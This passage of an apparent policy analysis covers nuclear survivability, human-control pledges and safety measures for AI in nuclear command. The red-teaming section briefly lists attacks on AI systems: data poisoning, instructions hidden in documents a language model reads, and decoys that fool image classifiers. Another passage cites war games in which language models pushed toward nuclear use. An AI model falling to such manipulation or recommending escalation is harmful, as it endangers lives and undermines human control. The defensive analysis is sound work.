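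Agreements, such as limits on missile defences or a requirement to give notice of missile tests, could reduce the fear itself. They are the only response discussed here that would make both sides safer without giving either a new weapon. The Pentagon says Beijing has shown no interest in comprehensive arms control talks or in a system for notifying the United States of launches. China's reluctance is understandable, because inspections and declarations could help the United States find Chinese weapons, and the side with fewer weapons has more to lose. A promise to give notice of tests would reveal much less. The United States could also limit its own missile defences and counterforce weapons without an agreement. Zhang expects the final size of China's arsenal to depend heavily on which of these Washington builds.

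### When believing is enough

China could make any of these responses because it believes its weapons are vulnerable, even if they aren't. Suppose it wants an average of ten missiles to survive an attack. It needs 20 if its planners think half would survive, but 200 if they think only 5% would. The extra 180 are due entirely to the more pessimistic estimate, which might be wrong. American planners would see 200 missiles and might conclude that China was preparing for something more ambitious than retaliation.

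The attacker's beliefs matter too. Li argued that China worried mainly about nuclear coercion, in which an enemy threatens a nuclear attack to get its way, and less about an actual attack. On this view, China has to show during a crisis that some of its weapons would survive. If American leaders wrongly believed they had found every launcher, they might press China much harder over Taiwan, and China might or might not give way.

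Academic work can also add to Chinese worries. Li cited Lieber and Press, who argued in an article that the United States could already destroy China's long-range nuclear force, and that this could give American leaders leverage in a crisis. Even a Chinese planner who doubted the calculation could worry that someone in Washington might believe it. Li therefore wanted experts from the two countries to debate the tracking of mobile missiles openly, as they had debated missile defence, so that neither government would base its policy on exaggerated claims.

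### North Korea's smaller arsenal

North Korea has about 60 warheads and enough material for at least 30 more. 38 North's *Is North Korea Pursuing a “Juche-Oriented” Nuclear Triad?* says it has at least ten intercontinental missiles, although Kristensen and Korda see no public evidence that it has a working warhead for them. If it had exactly ten, each on its own launcher with an independent 5% chance of surviving, the chance that at least one survived would be only 40%.

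North Korea's submarines are too noisy to hide from American and South Korean forces, so it relies on mobile launchers. 38 North considers these highly survivable once they leave their bases, and points out that Iraq and Yemen's Houthi movement hid theirs from much stronger air forces. Iran also kept some of its launchers hidden in the recent war, but Israel and the United States seem to have hunted them more successfully. North Korea is also small enough for drones outside its borders to watch many of its roads.

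China could lose most of its launchers and still retaliate. North Korea has much less room for error, particularly against the United States, and its launchers are safest if they disperse before the fighting starts. Its leaders would therefore have to order them out early in a crisis, when American and South Korean officers might take the movement as preparation for an attack.

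## Government promises of human control and safety reviews

Since 2022, several nuclear-armed states have promised that people, not AI, will control the use of their nuclear weapons. Most of these promises concern the decision to launch. A leader who keeps that decision can still base it on false data, send the order over a compromised network, or rely on forces an enemy has already found.

### From the 2022 statement to the UN vote

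In August 2022, France, the United Kingdom and the United States submitted a joint paper to a conference reviewing the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. They promised to keep human control of and involvement in "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" about nuclear use. Read literally, "informing" extends the promise beyond the order to fire to the sensors and software used to warn a leader that an attack is under way.

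Sixty countries adopted a similar non-binding pledge at a summit on military AI in Seoul in September 2024, but China did not, according to GZERO Media's *China’s nuclear noncommitment*. China accepted a narrower statement two months later. Presidents Biden and Xi met in Lima on 16 November and affirmed the need for "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", in the White House wording quoted in *Biden and Xi agree humans, not AI, should decide*. New Hampshire Public Radio (2024) reported that China had never said this before. Center for AI Policy's *Biden and Xi’s Statement on AI and Nuclear* (2024) pointed out that the statement is not binding.

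In the United States, the Biden administration issued a national security memo in October 2024 that prohibited using AI to get around existing launch procedures, according to GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes*. A later president can replace such a memo without asking Congress. That December, Congress stated in section 1638 of the defence authorisation act for 2025 that AI should not compromise "the principle of requiring positive human actions" in carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration* describes the section as a statement of policy, which sets out what Congress wants but usually gives nobody a specific duty. A stricter bill introduced in 2023, the Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act, would have barred federal spending on launching nuclear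 weapons without meaningful human control.

A UN General Assembly committee approved a resolution on AI in nuclear command in November 2025 by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions, according to Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. The full Assembly adopted it on 1 December as resolution 80/23, by 118 votes to 9 with 44 abstentions, according to the United Nations. The resolution demands human control and oversight until all nuclear weapons have been eliminated, but Assembly resolutions of this kind do not bind governments.

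Every nuclear weapons state opposed the resolution or abstained, according to RSIS's *Global governance of the AI nuclear nexus* (2026), an analysis from a Singapore research school. North Korea, Israel and Russia voted against it. So did France, Britain and the United States, which had promised much the same thing in 2022. These three may still support human control, since the resolution also contains language that a state relying on deterrence would be reluctant to endorse. Its text, UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), begins by calling the elimination of nuclear weapons the only absolute guarantee against their use. Still, the vote suggests that these governments prefer promises they have worded themselves. Observer Research Foundation's *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* describes the divide between nuclear and non-nuclear states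 as one of the main limits on what the resolution can achieve.

### The two summits of 2026

Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in May 2026 that their governments should hold talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). At a three-day summit in Washington that September, the two governments set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, which the Trump administration calls "super intelligence" or SI, and agreed to create a communication channel for AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' written accounts, which match almost word for word. They also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

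The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told CNBC that they had agreed on human involvement in military decisions that use AI. Reuters' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes several versions of the agreement from him. Bessent first spoke of "any military decisions", then of "major military actions", and later said that no major military operation should be launched "without a human being involved". The first version would apply to an officer using AI to choose a single target, but the last applies only to the start of a large operation.

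The Chinese written account is much less specific. According to the Xinhua report in Xiong's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said the two countries should jointly guard against AI's security risks and "ensure that AI always remains under human control". The report presents this as Xi's remark, not as an agreement between the leaders, and does not mention military or nuclear uses of AI. The White House published its account of the trip on 20 November. Reuters relied on Bessent's interview for the agreement on military decisions. Eight days after the interview, neither side had explained how the agreement would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

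| Date | Who | What people are to control | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2022 | France, UK, US | Actions critical to informing and executing decisions on nuclear use | Declared policy |
| November 2024 | Biden and Xi | The decision to use nuclear weapons | Joint statement, not binding |
| December 2024 | US Congress | Carrying out the president's decision | Statement of policy in a US act |
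| December 2025 | UN General Assembly | Nuclear command systems that use AI | Recommendation, with no nuclear weapons state in favour |
| November 2026 | Trump and Xi, according to Bessent | Major military operations | One official's spoken account |

The Shenzhen understanding is broader than the Lima statement because it isn't limited to nuclear weapons. It also seems weaker, since a person can be involved in a decision without controlling it. The strike on the school in Minab, which people approved without checking recent images, would satisfy Bessent's last version.

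### What the promises leave exposed

None of these promises limits detection. A country could keep every launch decision in human hands and still use AI to search satellite images for an opponent's mobile launchers. The opponent would still have the same reasons to build more missiles or fire them sooner. The SIPRI report *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025) suggests that nuclear-armed states tell one another which features of AI systems they find destabilising. China might name the continuous tracking of launchers. But in doing so, China could reveal which US tools it fears most, and Washington would probably be unwilling to give up a tool that might limit the damage from a nuclear war.

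The promises also mostly leave out disruption. If an intruder blocks the link between a president and a missile crew, the president can still decide but may be unable to get the order through. The intruder may not use AI at all. The 2022 statement comes closest to covering this because it includes "executing" decisions, but it only describes how the three governments will run their own systems and does not commit them not to interfere with other countries' systems.

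A promise of human control should help most with the risk of misreading. It rules out the worst arrangement, in which software detects an attack and fires without human approval. It still allows a more likely one, in which one model combines the sensor reports, another summarises them, and a leader has a few minutes to decide. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, argues that it is unclear what meaningful human control would be if leaders rely on AI's assessments, or if AI leaves them so little time that they have to. Automation bias, the tendency to trust automated systems too much, makes this problem worse.

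A model may also influence which options a leader considers. Su and colleagues cite several studies and war games in which large language models contributed to escalation or nuclear use. In one war game, a model's justification for using nuclear weapons was "We have it! Let's use it", according to the Center for AI Policy. War games are a poor guide to how a president would react to such advice, and newer models may behave differently. But if a president chose from a list of options that such a model had drafted, the president would still be making the decision, so this would not break any promise in the table except perhaps the first and fourth.

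Governments have not agreed on what human control means. For some, it means a human "in the loop", who must approve an action before it happens, while for others it may mean a human "on the loop", who watches the system and can stop it. The difference is small when there are hours to decide, but in a missile attack, a person with two minutes to stop the system is in a much worse position than one who must approve the action first. Su and colleagues found broad agreement that people should keep control of nuclear decisions, but states have yet to define which actions this covers.

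### Why a narrow promise may still be useful

Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, acknowledged that neither country had been about to give AI control of its nuclear weapons. He defended the Lima statement as "a good place to start" and as evidence that two rivals could still manage some risks together, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Biden, Xi agree they won’t give AI control over nuclear weapons* (2024).

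Some evidence supports this argument. China stayed out of the broader Seoul pledge in September 2024 and accepted the narrower one in November. The wording may not explain China's choice, because a meeting between two presidents also carries more prestige than a summit of 100 countries. But a promise is clearly easier to get when neither side has to give up a weapon or reveal a secret.

The promise may also become more valuable. A state that moves towards launch on warning, as China seems to be doing, has only minutes to respond, and its planners may eventually propose letting software order retaliation if its leaders are dead or unreachable. That idea is easier to reject if the president has already rejected it in public. Other governments can ask a state that has promised human control how it trains its officers and what they see on their screens. RSIS similarly values resolution 80/23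 mainly as a basis for further talks.

Defenders of human-control promises have no answer to the problem of verification. An inspector would need to examine the command system in detail, which would show an enemy where to attack it, and a software update could change the arrangement the next day. The promises are therefore useful as statements of intent, but they give an opponent little reassurance in a crisis.

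### Independent fail-safe reviews

The Nuclear Threat Initiative wants every nuclear-armed state to carry out fail-safe reviews, in which independent experts periodically examine the whole nuclear system for ways an accident, a misunderstanding or an unauthorised person could lead to nuclear use. The United States announced a similar independent review in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, covering the safety, security and reliability of its nuclear weapons, command system and attack warning.

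The organisation argues that AI undermines several assumptions behind earlier reviews, including that a system behaves largely as its designers intended and that engineers can test it adequately. Reviewers would first have to find where AI is used, including in intelligence programs outside the formal command system. They could then look for flaws that testing each system separately would miss, such as one model processing both satellite and radar data.

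The findings of a safety review would have to stay secret, so a rival could not check them and might see a public summary at most. But much of the benefit doesn't depend on the rival. If American reviewers found and removed a shared fault in the warning system, a false alarm would become less likely whether or not China knew about the fix. This is a major advantage over promises, which work only if the other side believes them.

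Finding qualified reviewers would be hard. The Nuclear Threat Initiative notes that the people who build advanced AI generally don't understand nuclear operations, and that many nuclear operators don't understand advanced AI. A review every few years would also fall behind software that changes every few months. Governments can also ignore reviewers' recommendations. The GAO's recommendations on the Pentagon's wider command network, for example, were still open in mid-2026.

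Independent reviews are harder to carry out in countries where nobody can safely criticise the armed forces or their leader. Xi may want to know about faults in China's missile force, but reviewers who depend on him for their careers may be slow to question a system he has approved.

### Assessing and attacking each use of AI

A review of the whole system can miss problems in a particular program. The Federation of American Scientists memo therefore proposes a standard risk assessment for each use of AI in the American nuclear enterprise. Pentagon policy offices, Strategic Command, the warhead agency and the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, would write it together. The Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office would then apply it with Strategic Command.

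The assessment would be stricter where a failure could lead to escalation. A program that interprets early-warning data would have to pass much harder tests than one that models how warheads age. The warhead program might leak secrets if it were insecure, but nobody has to act on its output within minutes. Evaluators would test a model on data like what it would handle in service and measure how often it confidently presented false information. They would also test it together with operators who were tired, distracted or under pressure.

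These tests with people are probably the most useful part of the proposal because they would show whether human control works in practice, but they would take a long time. A model and crew that failed in 1% of cases would still have about a 5% chance of passing 300 independent tests in a row (0.99^300). Evaluators would therefore need about 300 tests without a failure to be reasonably sure that the failure rate was below 1%, and about 3,000 to be as sure that it was below 0.1%. At ten tests a week, 3,000 would take almost six years, and the developers would probably have replaced the model by then. The results would also apply only to situations like those tested.

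Resistance to deception needs separate tests, because an enemy would look for the rare cases in which the model fails. The memo recommends red-teaming, in which specialists attack the system as an enemy would. They might poison its training data, hide instructions in a document that a language model will read, or build decoys that its image classifier mistakes for missiles. They would then observe whether the operators noticed. DARPA has long experience with this work. The red team would have to use a separate copy of the system to avoid repeating the false alarm of November 1979.

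Red teams can try only the attacks they know or can invent, while an opponent may save its best tricks for a war. The memo refers to testing against "known attacks". A system that passed would be usefully safer against careless or familiar deception, but its owner should not treat the result as proof that nobody could fool it.

The proposal also creates a conflict of interest, because Strategic Command would help write and run the test while wanting AI to help modernise its command system. Adding DARPA and the AI office to the Nuclear Weapons Council, which coordinates nuclear programmes between the defence and energy departments, would bring in more expertise, but both offices also promote new technology. The assessments would be more credible if outside reviewers could inspect them. Congress could verify that the Pentagon had done them, but a foreign government could not.

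### A line for AI incidents

The channel that Washington and Beijing agreed in September 2026 is the furthest advanced of these measures, because both governments have committed to it in writing. A report hosted by Tsinghua CISS, a research centre in Beijing, explains why they might need one, warning that amid deep mistrust either side could easily mistake a cyber incident involving AI for intentional escalation.

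Suppose American officers find an AI program probing a satellite ground station that serves nuclear forces, and trace it to China. It might belong to the Chinese military, to criminals, or to a company that has lost control of an experiment. A quick call could establish whether the Chinese government knew about the program and was trying to stop it. The person who answered would need enough technical knowledge to understand the question and enough authority to act on it.

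Past talks suggest that setting up a channel for military AI incidents between the United States and China will take work. When the two countries discussed military AI in Geneva in May 2024, the United States sent mainly technical experts and China sent political and foreign policy officials, according to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*. If they staffed the channel the same way, engineers would be talking to diplomats. The governments also have to agree on what counts as an incident. Serious calls would get lost among minor ones if the list were too long, but a list that is too short might leave out incidents nobody expected.

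Each side can easily check that the AI channel works by making test calls, but it cannot verify the other's answers, because a government that had ordered an intrusion would deny it in much the same words as one that had not. The channel may also be too slow in a crisis. India and Pakistan had a military hotline in May 2025, but on the last day of the fighting it took their officers hours to speak. The AI channel could help with a suspicious intrusion discovered over several days, but it would do very little about a false missile warning. The faster military crisis communications that the two governments also promised seem more relevant to that.

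### Limits on hacking nuclear command

States could also agree not to carry out cyber operations against one another's nuclear command systems, the measure that most directly addresses disruption. Dmitri Alperovitch wants nuclear command off limits, while James Acton puts more hope in steps each government can take on its own.

Intelligence agencies would strongly resist a ban on both spying and sabotage, since access to an opponent's command system might give the best warning of a launch. A ban on sabotage alone would be easier to accept but less reassuring, because the victim can't tell spying from preparation for sabotage.

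Neither version is easy to verify. Engineers may not find hidden software for years, and when they do, they may not know who planted it. A state could also plant software that looked like a rival's. The agreement would therefore depend mostly on each side's fear of being caught, which would be a weak deterrent in the months before a war.

The parties would also need to know which networks the ban covered. Listing their nuclear systems would help an enemy that meant to cheat, but without a list, an intruder trying to obey the ban might enter one by mistake. The American plan to connect nuclear command to a wider military network makes it harder to define which networks are covered. Keeping a few essential links separate would give a ban a clearly defined set of systems to protect.

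Even without an international agreement, a government can require its president or a senior minister to approve any cyber operation that might reach a foreign nuclear system. Officials would have to explain what they hoped to learn, how the other side might react if it discovered the operation, and whether the software could spread. This rule would not reassure the opponent, who could not see it at work, but it would reduce the chance that a cyber unit looking for conventional military secrets set off a nuclear alarm without its leaders' knowledge.
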